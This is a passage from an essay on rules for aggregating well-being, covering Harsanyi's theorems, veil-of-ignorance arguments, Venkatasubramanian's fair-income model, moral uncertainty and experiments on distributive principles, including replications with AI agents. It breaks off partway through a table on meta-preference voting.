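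The Encyclopedia notes that any ranking of outcomes that counts equalising transfers as improvements must either go against everyone's interests in some gambles or sometimes choose an option whose outcome it will rank below the alternative's, whatever happens. Ranking by total happiness avoids both problems.

That is the best argument for the sum, but a prioritarian can question whether the Pareto condition should carry so much weight. Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue for deciding as one would with full information. The planner already knows that one person will be at 80 and the other at 20, but not which. Whoever turned out to be at 20, the planner would then wish to have chosen 46 each. Others hold that what matters for Carlie is how well her life actually goes, so her expected well-being doesn't matter in itself.

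A utilitarian can reply that when no one knows who will lose, refusing the gamble overrides both people for the sake of a loser who, at the time, also has reason to want it. The dispute is over whether a planner must justify the choice to people as they face the risk or as they live with the result.

Another objection applies when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose a bet will help Ann and hurt Ben if it rains, and do the reverse if it stays dry. If Ann is sure it will rain and Ben is sure it won't, both favour the bet, although one of them must be mistaken. Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont think society should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. The 1955 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that everyone assigns the same probabilities, which is rarely true of real populations.

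### Does the sum add up well-being?

Even if all three premises are true, the sum in the theorem is only a sum of the utilities that represent rankings of lotteries. Amartya Sen in the 1970s, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think these utilities measure well-being. The missing premise, often called Bernoulli, is that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them higher expected well-being.

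Suppose the scores in the shared example measure well-being, and someone has an equal chance of being at 2 or 8. The expected level is 5, but if a loss matters more to this person than an equal gain, the gamble may be no better for them than a guaranteed level below 5. The table shows three degrees of such caution, on the assumption that everyone is equally cautious.

| Certain level that is as good as an equal chance of 2 or 8 | Utility at a well-being of *w* | Policy with the highest total utility |
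|---|---|---|
| 5 | *w* | A |
| 4.5 | √*w* | A |
| 3.2 | −1/*w* | D |

All three rows satisfy Harsanyi's premises, but in the second and third the planner adds up transformed well-being, just as a prioritarian would. Among rules in Atkinson's family, the choice switches from A to D when the certain level falls below about 3.3. Caution of this kind also removes the conflict in the case of Carlie and Dave. If their utilities are square roots, an equal chance of 80 or 20 is as good for each as a certain 45, so both are better off with 46. An ex post prioritarian then satisfies the Pareto condition, while the utilitarian who takes the gamble violates it.

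People also differ in how cautious they are. If Ann's utility is *w* and Ben's is √*w*, each point of well-being Ben gains adds less to the sum than the last, while Ann's points all add the same amount. Ben's dislike of gambling alone would make him lose priority as he became better off.

Sen wrote in 1976 that people who talk about welfare need not mean the utilities that represent choices under risk. He suggested that his own welfare numbers came from introspection about how well off people are and how large the gaps between them are. Harsanyi never fully answered this objection. In a 1977 rejoinder, he wrote that anyone who accepted his premises would choose policies as a utilitarian does, and that refusing to call the utilities "welfare" was a pointless "camouflage operation".

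Greaves traces the disagreement to the word "well-being". She compares the dispute to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means side length, but not if it means volume, and in ordinary usage it could mean either. In the same way, people before the 1940s could say that one life was better than another, but "how much better" may have had no definite meaning. Harsanyi then made "well-being" precise by tying it to gambles, and on that definition the theorem supports adding up well-being. Broome similarly doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another.

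If Greaves is right, critics need another definite scale before they can say that Harsanyi chose the wrong one. She finds few candidates. One is the number of just-distinguishable steps between two states of happiness. Another is whatever quantity in the brain produces happiness, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron. But nothing guarantees that twice as many steps, or twice the firing rate, makes twice as much difference to how good a life is. The scale based on gambles at least comes from judgements about what is better for people. Greaves calls her conclusion tentative because it depends on an unsettled theory of how words get their meanings.

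Her reply shows that Harsanyi did not change the subject, but it also narrows what his theorem can justify. A government that counts WELLBYs uses a different scale, based on survey answers. If people would refuse a gamble with equal chances of gaining and losing a point of life satisfaction, Harsanyi's premises require the government to convert the points into utilities before adding them up, and the result could favour the worse off.

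### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had offered a different argument in 1953. An impartial observer ranks policies as if they had an equal chance of being each member of society. Policy A then becomes a lottery with a one-in-eleven chance of each level in its row. The observer ranks lotteries by expected utility and, when imagining being Ann for certain, adopts Ann's own ranking of them. The observer therefore ranks policies by the sum of everyone's utilities. The weights are equal because the chances are equal, and the comparisons between people come from the observer's judgements about being one person rather than another.

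Choosing without knowing who one will be is now known as choosing behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's term. Rawls kept the idea but concluded that people behind the veil would make the worst position as good as possible, because in his version they have no basis for assigning probabilities and are choosing the terms of their whole lives. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone who always judged options by their worst possible result could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

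Both conclusions come directly from an attitude to risk. Other attitudes give other rules, as the table shows for the shared example.

| How the observer judges a lottery over levels | Rule for society | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| By its expected level | Mean | A |
| By its worst level | Minimum | D |
| By a quantile of its possible levels | That quantile | B for the median, D for the 10% quantile |
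| By a risk-weighted average | Buchak's rank-weighted rule | A with squared weights, D with cubed weights |
| By its single most likely level | Mode | C |
| By its spread alone | Equality | E |

Buchak thinks the observer should give extra weight to the possibility of ending up badly off, which leads to her own rule. An observer who follows expected utility but rejects the Bernoulli premise may become a prioritarian. The veil therefore turns a disagreement about fairness into a disagreement about risk without resolving it, and it treats one person's loss as a risk that another person has run.

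McCarthy and colleagues show that one version of the veil follows from impartiality and a weak Pareto-like condition, without assuming expected utility. They assume a single ranking of prospects that applies to everyone. Suppose we add to any lottery over two people, Ann and Ben, a fair coin toss that decides whether they swap places. If society is impartial, the toss makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Ann and Ben then have the same prospect, an equal chance of Ann's original prospect and Ben's. Society should rank lotteries of this kind by how good the shared prospect is for either person, so its ranking is the one an individual would have behind the veil. Diamond would reject the claim that the toss makes the lottery no better, because he thinks it makes the lottery fairer.

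With a fixed population, these premises are compatible with any ranking of distributions, including the median's. To recover the sum, McCarthy and colleagues can add a strong form of the ex ante Pareto condition instead of assuming expected utility. Rank-weighting then violates this condition. Suppose Ben is at 20 whatever happens, and Ann can either be at 5 for certain or have an equal chance of 2 or 12. With squared weights, her gamble is worth 2 + (1/2)² × 10, or 4.5, so the certain 5 is better for her. But behind the veil, the certain option is worth 5 + (1/2)² × 15, or 8.75, and the gamble is worth 2 + (3/4)² × 10 + (1/2)² × 8, or about 9.63. Society would have to choose a gamble that is worse for Ann and makes no difference to Ben.

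Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a society that follows expected utility and respects every improvement in anyone's prospects must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Equal weights require anonymity and a common unit, and a sum of well-being also requires the Bernoulli premise. A planner who accepts all these premises must choose A. A planner can choose D and still keep all three of the original premises by holding that a chance of losing well-being matters more to each person than an equal chance of gaining it.

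## Whether statistics, nature or moral facts select a rule

Harsanyi's premises are partly moral claims. Some people have hoped to avoid such premises by finding a rule in statistics or in nature. Others think moral premises can be true or false, and that reason can discover which are true.

### Averages as best guesses

Suppose a statistician knows the eleven levels in policy A and has to guess the happiness of someone chosen at random. The best guess depends on how errors are penalised. The table compares four guesses, with the lowest penalty in each column in bold. In the fourth column, an overestimate counts one and a half times as much as an underestimate of the same size.

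| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average error, overestimates weighted 1.5 | Chance of an inexact guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.18 (mean) | **8.88** | 2.74 | 3.43 | 100% |
| 6 (median) | 8.91 | **2.73** | 3.36 | 91% |
| 5 (40% quantile) | 10.27 | 2.82 | **3.23** | 91% |
| 3 (mode) | 19.00 | 3.36 | 3.41 | **73%** |

Raising a guess slightly moves it away from everyone below it and towards everyone above it. If error is measured by distance, these effects balance at the median, where half the people are on each side. If error is measured by squared distance, someone twice as far away has twice the effect, and the balance point is the mean. If error is measured by distance but overestimates count 1.5 times as much as underestimates, the balance point has 40% of people below it.

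Statisticians can therefore defend any of these figures as the best guess for some purpose. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) warns against asking for a "best" forecast without saying how errors will be scored. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knows the process behind the prices and always reports the true mean. Another always predicts 0.05, yet has the lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because the mean is a poor guess when forecasts are scored by absolute error.

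None of these costs measures how well a society is doing. A bad guess about Ann's happiness doesn't make her less happy. If accurate guesses were the goal, a planner would choose policy E, where a guess of 3 is always right and every cost in the table is zero. A planner could instead use a cost function that represents moral loss, but choosing one would require the value judgement that statistics was supposed to replace.

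Statistics also cannot eliminate a rule on technical grounds. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no loss function makes the mode the best guess for continuous distributions in general, and *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) extends the result to indirect methods. The nearest substitute gives no penalty for errors up to a fixed size, which makes the best guess the midpoint of the fixed-width interval containing the most people. Gneiting proves a similar negative result for the average of the worst losses, the financial counterpart of the superquantile. These results make it hard to compare forecasters by their average errors. But a planner who already has the distribution can calculate both the mode and the superquantile, and the difficulty of scoring forecasters has no bearing on whether the worst off should have priority.

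### From what people desire to what society should do

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill accepts that nobody can prove a first principle by reasoning, but he thinks facts can still support one. He argues that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Since each person desires their own happiness, he concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to all people together.

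David Hume had described the difficulty with such arguments in 1740. He noticed that writers on morality would make claims about what is the case and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be the case. An "ought" doesn't follow from premises that contain only "is", so the argument needs a further premise to connect them. "Visible" means that people can see something, whereas "desirable" means that it is worth wanting. Mill therefore needs a premise about value, namely that what everyone wants for its own sake is worth wanting. This premise is plausible because, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) points out, if happiness isn't desirable, all of humanity has made the same huge mistake.

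The step from each person to everyone matters more for choosing a rule. Mill wrote elsewhere that if A's happiness, B's and C's are all good, "the sum of these goods must be a good". Critics call this the fallacy of composition, which assumes that a whole must have the properties of its parts. Even if we accept the step, it doesn't show that we should maximise the total. If everyone's happiness is good, then a gain that makes nobody worse off is an improvement, but this is also true under leximin and every prioritarian rule. Mill also needs the premise that a unit of happiness counts equally whoever has it, which doesn't follow from each person wanting their own happiness.

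Evolutionary accounts of happiness don't select a rule either. On a common view, pleasure and pain evolved because they led animals to eat, mate and avoid injury. An animal that stayed content after one good meal would have been slower to look for the next, so natural selection may have favoured contentment that fades. If so, a planner should expect some of the happiness from a pay rise to disappear as people get used to it. That changes the happiness levels in the table, but not how to combine them. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not those descendants are happy, but concluding that society ought to maximise descendants requires a further value premise that few people would accept.

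### A formula for fair incomes

A more ambitious argument from nature uses the physics of gases. In *What is the Fairest Inequality of Income?*, the chemical engineer Venkatasubramanian claims that the fairest distribution of pay in an ideal free market is lognormal. He presents this as a mathematical answer to a question that economists had left open for two centuries.

Venkatasubramanian and Luo (2018), in *How much income inequality is fair?*, give each worker an "effective utility" of

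α ln *S* − β(ln *S*)² − γ ln *N*,

where *S* is the worker's salary and *N* is the number of people at the same salary level. The first term is the benefit of the pay, the second is the cost of the effort, and the third is the cost of competing with peers for a better future. Workers move to any level that offers them more. As a level fills up it becomes less attractive, and people stop moving when every level gives the same effective utility.

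For example, let α be 5, β be 2 and γ be 1, and measure salaries in tens of thousands of dollars. Before counting competition, a job is worth 2.50 at $20,000, 3.09 at $40,000 and 1.75 at $80,000, where the extra effort outweighs the extra pay. With competition included, the three levels are equally attractive when, for every 100 people earning $40,000, about 56 earn $20,000 and 26 earn $80,000. Over many evenly spaced salaries, the number of people at each salary follows a lognormal curve.

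The curve describes incomes, but everyone in the model has the same effective utility. The mean, median, mode and minimum of effective utility are therefore equal, and the result gives no reason to maximise one rather than another.

Venkatasubramanian and Luo add that this outcome also maximises total effective utility, but that result depends on the logarithm in the competition term. Suppose instead that each job loses one point for every person in it, and that ten workers choose between two jobs worth 10 and 4. Eight settle in the better job and two in the other, so everyone gets 2 points and the total is 20. With seven and three, seven people would get 3 points and three would get 1, for a total of 24. The planner again has to choose between a higher total and a higher minimum. Venkatasubramanian, Luo and Sethuraman (2014), in *Game theory, statistical mechanics, and income inequality*,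 acknowledge that other formulas are possible. They like theirs partly because it reproduces the standard equations for gas molecules, but that is not evidence that it describes workers.

The argument relies on a principle of fairness, that people's rewards should be equal after accounting for their contributions. In Venkatasubramanian's example, two people do the same job, and one earns $100 for one hour while the other earns $200 for two. Most people would find that fair, but someone who thinks pay should also reflect need could object to the general principle. The 2014 paper says that a company paying everyone the same salary may seem fair in a moral sense but is unfair "in an economic sense", which is the sense used in the derivation.

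Treating entropy as a measure of fairness adds a further value premise. The entropy of a set of probabilities is highest when they are all equal. In a box of gas divided into parts of equal size, entropy is highest when a molecule is equally likely to be in any part, and Venkatasubramanian and Luo regard this as treating the parts fairly. But fairness is owed to people, not to parts of a box or salary levels.

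Maximising entropy also gives different answers under different constraints. *Fairness Is an Emergent Self-Organized Property of the Free Market for Labor* (Venkatasubramanian, 2010) notes that it leads to an exponential distribution for the energy of gas molecules and a lognormal one for wages. *Rawls' Fairness, Income Distribution and Alarming Level of Gini Coefficient* (2014) starts from a different fairness axiom and derives an exponential distribution of income. Even in Venkatasubramanian's model, the result depends on how employers divide the pay scale. With the figures above, evenly spaced salaries give a median income of about $44,800. If each level instead pays a fixed percentage more than the one below, the curve is still lognormal but the median is about $34,900.

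The model also assumes that everyone has the same preferences. When two groups weigh pay, effort and competition differently, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues get a mixture of two lognormal curves, and effective utility can differ between the groups. In *Review of Venkat Venkatasubramanian, How Much Inequality is Fair?*, Cojanu (2019) quotes the book's assumption that "all other requirements of social justice have already been satisfied" and argues that the theory derives its idea of fairness from its idea of capitalism.

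Venkatasubramanian nevertheless offers the curve as a target for taxes and transfers. He estimates that the bottom 90% of Americans earn about 24% less than their fair share. *Quantifying fair income distribution in Thailand* (2024) objects that the ideal market's conditions don't hold in real life. *Invisible hand and arbitrage equilibrium in the self-organizing dynamics of pattern formation* (2023), which restates the income formula, compares such models to the ideal gas. Nobody thinks a real gas should behave more like an ideal one, so a government that moves incomes towards the curve needs a separate reason to think the curve is good. That reason has to come from the principle about contribution.

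### Whether reason can discover the rule

Hume's distinction implies that every argument for a rule needs a value premise, but leaves open whether such premises can be true. Moral realists think they can be, regardless of what anyone believes or wants. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that we can grasp a few moral axioms directly by reason, as we do the axioms of mathematics. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than anyone else's.

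The realist's case is strongest where a rule gives an absurd result. For example, the mode can fall even when everyone has become happier. A planner who opposes such a change to protect the mode seems to be making a mistake rather than expressing an unusual taste. If some verdicts about distributions are mistaken, others may be correct, and careful thought may identify more of the correct ones.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick with an argument from evolution. Many moral beliefs, such as that we should favour our relatives, would have helped our ancestors leave more descendants whether or not the beliefs were true, so finding them obvious is weak evidence for them. Equal concern for distant strangers has no such advantage, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that we are more likely to have reached it by reasoning.

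Even if that is right, it supports impartiality more than it supports the total. Leximin, the median and prioritarian rules also ignore who has which level. A prioritarian can accept that nobody's good is more important than anyone else's, since everyone at level 2 gets the same priority. To derive the sum, Sidgwick has to mean that equal gains matter equally however well off their recipients are, which prioritarians deny. The evolutionary argument can't settle this, because giving priority to badly off strangers is no better at spreading one's genes than adding up their happiness. Parfit, who was also a realist, took the priority view seriously.

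Anti-realists deny that there is an independent fact about which rule is right. Some think moral judgements express attitudes. Constructivists think a principle is correct only because people would accept it under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and consistent. Their best case here is the choice between A and D. Two planners can agree on everyone's happiness, the effects of each policy and all the theorems, and still disagree about whether A's higher total makes up for its lower levels at the bottom. It is hard to say what fact either planner has missed. Among power means, the choice switches when *q* is about −0.82, and it would be strange if there were an independent fact about whether the correct value is slightly higher or lower.

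A realist can answer that moral truth may be imprecise, so that a range of values is acceptable and others are wrong. Anti-realists can also criticise a planner's rule, by showing that it conflicts with the planner's other commitments or that its appeal depends on ignorance of its consequences. Someone who likes the median because it sounds democratic may give it up after seeing the five people at 0 or 1 in policy B. The two sides can therefore use many of the same arguments, though they disagree about what makes an argument succeed. Accepting realism or anti-realism doesn't settle which rule to use, since a realist still has to find out which rule is true and an anti-realist still has to decide which to adopt.

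### What "no right answer" can mean

In a 2019 interview, Wolfram said that ethics is not like mathematics and has no right answer. In a 2023 essay, he called the principles for AI systems "basically just a choice". These remarks could mean that no rule follows from mathematics alone, that no rule is correct, or that all rules are equally good.

The claim that mathematics alone does not select a rule for combining happiness is well supported. Every theorem that selects one needs premises, such as the strong Pareto condition or separability, that a planner can reject without contradicting any mathematics. Wolfram similarly says, in an interview excerpted in New Savanna (2023), that there is no mathematical definition of what we want AI systems to be like.

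Mathematics alone doesn't select a rule, but one could still be correct. The population of Norway doesn't follow from mathematics alone either, and it still has a correct value. A realist can say that moral truths are also true for non-mathematical reasons. The rules also needn't be equally good. Mathematics can't prove that making everyone happier is better than making everyone miserable, but this is no reason to be indifferent between them.

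Even if no rule is correct, some may be better than others, just as some novels are better than others though none is the correct one. Calling two rules equally good is an evaluation, so someone who denies that there are facts about which rules are good can't claim that as a fact. An anti-realist who values everyone's happiness can reject maximising the mode because it rules out some changes that help everybody. Wolfram himself doesn't treat all principles alike, since he expects people to want ones that give humans "some sort of 'good time'".

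Wolfram also rules out a perfect AI moral arbiter because people have never agreed on a single ethical code. Disagreement makes it hard to justify imposing a rule, but it doesn't prove that no rule is correct, since people also disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves. Lasting disagreement among informed and careful people is some evidence against a discoverable moral truth, though they may also disagree because the question is difficult or their interests differ.

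Wolfram's other argument compares ethical principles to axioms. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some statements undecided. Wolfram infers that there will always be new situations that a finite set of principles can't settle. That may be true of a complicated legal code, but the rules discussed here don't have this problem. The mean gives a definite ranking of any two finite lists of whole numbers. Predicting which list a policy will produce can be extremely hard, but that is uncertainty about consequences, not about how to rank them. Gödel's theorem is also usually taken to mean that any such set of axioms leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that undecided questions have no right answer.

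### Uncertainty between rules

A planner who can't tell which rule is right might give each one a probability and choose the policy with the highest expected score. This makes sense for a realist who is unsure of the truth, and for an anti-realist who is unsure what they would accept after more thought. Suppose the planner thinks the mean and the minimum are equally likely to be right. Policy A scores 6.18 on the mean and 2 on the minimum, for an expected score of 4.09. Policy D scores 4.82 and 4, for an expected score of 4.41, so the planner chooses D.

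Suppose the planner uses the total instead of the mean. The total and the mean rank these policies the same way, but A's average score becomes (68 + 2) ÷ 2, or 35, and D's becomes (53 + 4) ÷ 2, or 28.5, so the planner now chooses A. To average the scores, the planner needs to know how much a point on one rule matters compared with a point on the other, and neither rule contains that information.

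One solution is to rescale each rule's scores so that the best available policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The result can depend on a policy that neither rule favours. The table gives the average of the two rescaled scores, first with all five policies and then without E.

| Policies available | A on the mean | A on the minimum | A's average | D on the mean | D on the minimum | D's average |
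|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1 | **0.79** |
| A, B, C and D | 1 | 0.5 | **0.75** | 0.29 | 1 | 0.64 |

E has the lowest mean, so removing it makes C the worst policy on that rule. D is then much closer to the bottom of the range, and the planner switches from D to A, although neither policy has changed.

Even with a common scale, taking the expected score is itself an aggregation rule, a mean across moral theories instead of people. A cautious planner could instead choose the policy whose lowest score under any plausible rule is highest. Another could follow the single most probable rule, which is a kind of mode and so depends on how the planner groups the rules. Suppose the planner gives a probability of 40% to the mean, 35% to the minimum and 25% to leximin. The mean is the most probable rule, so the planner chooses A, although D is best under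 the other two rules, which have a combined probability of 60%. If the planner counts the minimum and leximin as versions of one view, that view is the most probable and the planner chooses D.

A planner may also be unsure which of these methods to use, and assigning probabilities to the methods raises the same question again. Some choices don't require any of these methods. The mean, the median, the mode and the minimum all rank D above E, so a planner who is unsure which of the four is right can still reject E without putting the four on a common scale.

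## Choosing a rule by agreement or vote

A planner who can't work out which rule is right could ask the people who will live under it to choose one. Harsanyi and Rawls made different predictions about what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, doubted that one person's reasoning could predict which rule a varied group would choose. They put students in roughly the position Harsanyi and Rawls had imagined and recorded what they chose.

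### Groups of five and four principles

Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran the experiment in Manitoba, Maryland and Florida, and Polish colleagues ran it in Warsaw. Each group of five students considered four principles for distributing income:

- Maximise the lowest income.
- Maximise the average income.
- Maximise the average, but only among distributions whose lowest income reaches a floor that the group sets.
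- Maximise the average, but only among distributions in which the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit that the group sets.

An instruction booklet illustrated the principles with the four distributions below. The share of households in each class comes from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with AI agents. The means are calculated from those shares.

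| Income class | Share | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
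| Mean | | **$20,750** | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

Maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a limit of $16,000 on the gap selects distribution 2. The median and the mode were not on the list, though groups could propose other principles. Maximising either the median or the mode would select distribution 1, where the middle class earns most.

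In the basic version, each student made four practice choices alone. After each choice, the student drew a slip that assigned them to an income class and showed what they would have received under the other principles. They were paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then had to agree on one principle, unanimously and by secret ballot, without knowing which distributions it would apply to or which class each member would land in. Discussion averaged about 25 minutes. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

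Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 (78%) chose the average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average, seven chose the average with a limit on the gap, and one chose the highest minimum. In discussions, students wanted to protect people at the bottom without removing the incentive to work. One wanted to be rich without "the feeling that there are people hungry". The philosopher Richard Hare had compared this attitude to buying fire insurance. People pay to rule out a calamity, but they don't give up everything else to make the worst case as good as possible.

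Seven groups, all in Warsaw, failed to reach the required unanimous decision. The experimenters there ended the session at the first impasse. In 56 of the 76 groups that did reach unanimity, at least one member agreed to a principle that was not their first choice.

### How high the floor should be

The groups agreed much less about the level of the floor. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each of the three North American sites, and almost $20,000 in Warsaw. In the booklet's example, a floor of $11,000 excludes none of the four distributions, so the group would get the one with the highest average, while a floor of $20,000 excludes all four. Two groups can therefore adopt the same principle and choose different policies. In the shared happiness example, a floor of 2 leads to policy A, a floor of 3 or 4 leads to D, and no policy meets a floor of 5.

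Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted to know whether students had set their own backgrounds aside. Students' economic circumstances, aspirations and other background characteristics did not predict which principle their group chose. But members' general support for redistribution explained 44% of the variation in the level of the floor, and 57% when combined with location. Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute the choice of principle to impartial reasoning and the level of the floor to bargaining. This division is hard to maintain, because the level determines how much a group will give up for its poorest members. The result gives some support to critics, cited in Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026), who doubt that people can set aside their social identities. Neuman suggests that AI systems might advise people on what is fair, though he questions whether people would take the advice.

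Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the stakes and the wording. Some groups saw wider gaps between rich and poor, some divided losses from a $40 credit instead of gains, and some read instructions that never mentioned justice. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the level of the floor, but each comparison had only three to seven groups on either side, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, varied the percentage of people who gained or lost and the size of their gains. He found that several biases known from choices about risk also affect choices about fair distribution.

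The experiment can't show how much the students' ignorance of their own place affected the groups' choices, because every group chose without that knowledge. Before any practice or discussion, 57% of students ranked the average with a floor first, so the groups' choices may partly reflect opinions their members already held.

Researchers have since run similar experiments with students in Japan and the Philippines and found much the same outcome. Deck and colleagues replaced the students with AI agents built on language models. In their main comparison, 29 of 33 AI groups chose the average with a floor, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. Three AI groups and seven human groups failed to agree. The seven human failures match the Warsaw groups that had to stop early. Among groups that agreed, the shares are closer, at 29 of 30 for AI groups and 23 of 27 for human groups.

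The AI result also depended on the model and the language. Fourteen of 33 groups using models from Chinese developers chose the highest minimum, compared with 4 of 33 using American models. Four of 34 groups failed to agree when the agents' descriptions were in English, and 15 of 34 failed when they were in Spanish. The agents' payoffs were symbolic, so their agreement is only weak evidence of which rules people would be willing to live under.

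### Unequal incomes and unequal happiness

Frohlich and Oppenheimer count the ten groups that maximised average income as the support for Harsanyi. But Harsanyi's rule maximises average utility, which an income floor can raise. Suppose a person's happiness is 10 minus 60 divided by their income in thousands of dollars, so that $12,000 gives 5 points and $30,000 gives 8. Average happiness is then 6.78 under distribution 1 and 6.86 under distribution 3. Someone who chooses distribution 3 may dislike unequal happiness, or may want the highest total happiness and think money matters more to the poor.

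Surveys about health avoid some of this ambiguity because they ask people to trade years of healthy life. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2017), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, surveyed 246 members of the public and fitted Atkinson's rule to their answers. The median γ, the parameter for inequality aversion, was 10.95. At the levels of health in England, this gives a health gain for the poorest fifth six to seven times the weight of the same gain for the richest fifth. With a γ that high, the rule selects D in the shared example.

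That figure shows strong concern about unequal health, but a planner should hesitate to put it into a formula. If γ is 10.95, giving everyone 67 healthy years is better than giving half the population 62 and the other half any number, however large. Few respondents would accept this, and Nebel and Stefánsson found the same problem when they extended mild judgements to large differences. The people given extra weight are poor as well as less healthy, so respondents may have wanted to compensate for poverty. Asking about happiness directly would again raise Broome's question of whether giving priority to the worse off differs from using another scale for happiness.

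Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that a large fraction of subjects reject the principle that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Subjects also care a great deal about why incomes differ. Someone may oppose a transfer because they think the high earner deserves the money, but a distribution doesn't record how anyone reached their level. The test that narrowed the five policies to A and D assumed that equalising transfers of well-being do no harm. These findings don't refute that assumption, but they show that a planner can't expect everyone to accept it.

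### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) compared people who knew their position in a group with people who didn't. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, on a field with either many or few trees, and earned more for a bigger harvest. The other three members were computer programs, though participants in four of the studies believed these members were human.

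Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people on the rich fields, or help those who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants knew which field they had, and others chose without knowing, behind a veil of ignorance.

The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of those who knew their field chose this principle, about 72% would choose it behind the veil.

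| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

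The larger studies give more reliable estimates, with an odds ratio between 2 and 3. The fifth study showed participants bar charts of the results but did not describe either principle in words, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The written descriptions may have prompted people to think about fairness or suggested which answer was fair.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The choice to maximise the harvest was less stable. Among people who had made that choice but would now do worse under it, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, as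 did 33% of the others.

Participants' explanations predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk or their politics did. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5% and political orientation for at most 2.5%. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged is likely to describe the choice as fair, so this is weak evidence that concern for fairness caused the choice.

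Most participants behind the veil favoured the disadvantaged, but only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups maximised the lowest income. The difference may come from the options offered, because a participant who wanted a decent minimum and then the largest possible harvest had to pick one aim or the other. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommend testing a principle that combines the two.

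*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 people, in which thinking behind the veil made participants more likely to favour the greater good. This need not conflict with Weidinger's result. If one option saves nine lives and another saves one, somebody dies either way, so the minimum is the same and the options differ only in how many people are saved. *Decisions behind the veil* reports wide support for utilitarianism in an experiment that also offered fair equality of opportunity. *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (2021) reports support for maximising the minimum, but finds that people's reasons match neither Rawls's nor Harsanyi's.

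The experiments show that people often accept some protection for the worst off, and that the options and the wording affect how much. Frohlich and Oppenheimer claim that the average with a floor is ethically valid because people chose it under impartial conditions. This follows only if whatever people would choose under such conditions is fair. A constructivist may accept that premise, but a realist can say that impartial people may still be wrong. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can inform the debate about principles for AI but can't settle it.

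### Meta-preference utilitarianism

In *Meta-preference Utilitarianism*, a short essay on The Philosophy Forum, Bob Jacobs thinks nobody can decide objectively between the total, the average and the median, so society should maximise whatever most people want it to maximise. He proposes a weighted vote rather than a search for impartial conditions. Each person gives every rule a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits their preferences. A planner multiplies each score by how much that person cares about the question, also rated from 0 to 1, and adds up the results for each rule.

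In the following example, the last three columns show each person's scores after this multiplication. The bottom three rows compare different ways of combining these scores, with the winner in bold.

| | How much they care | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Dan | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Eve | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
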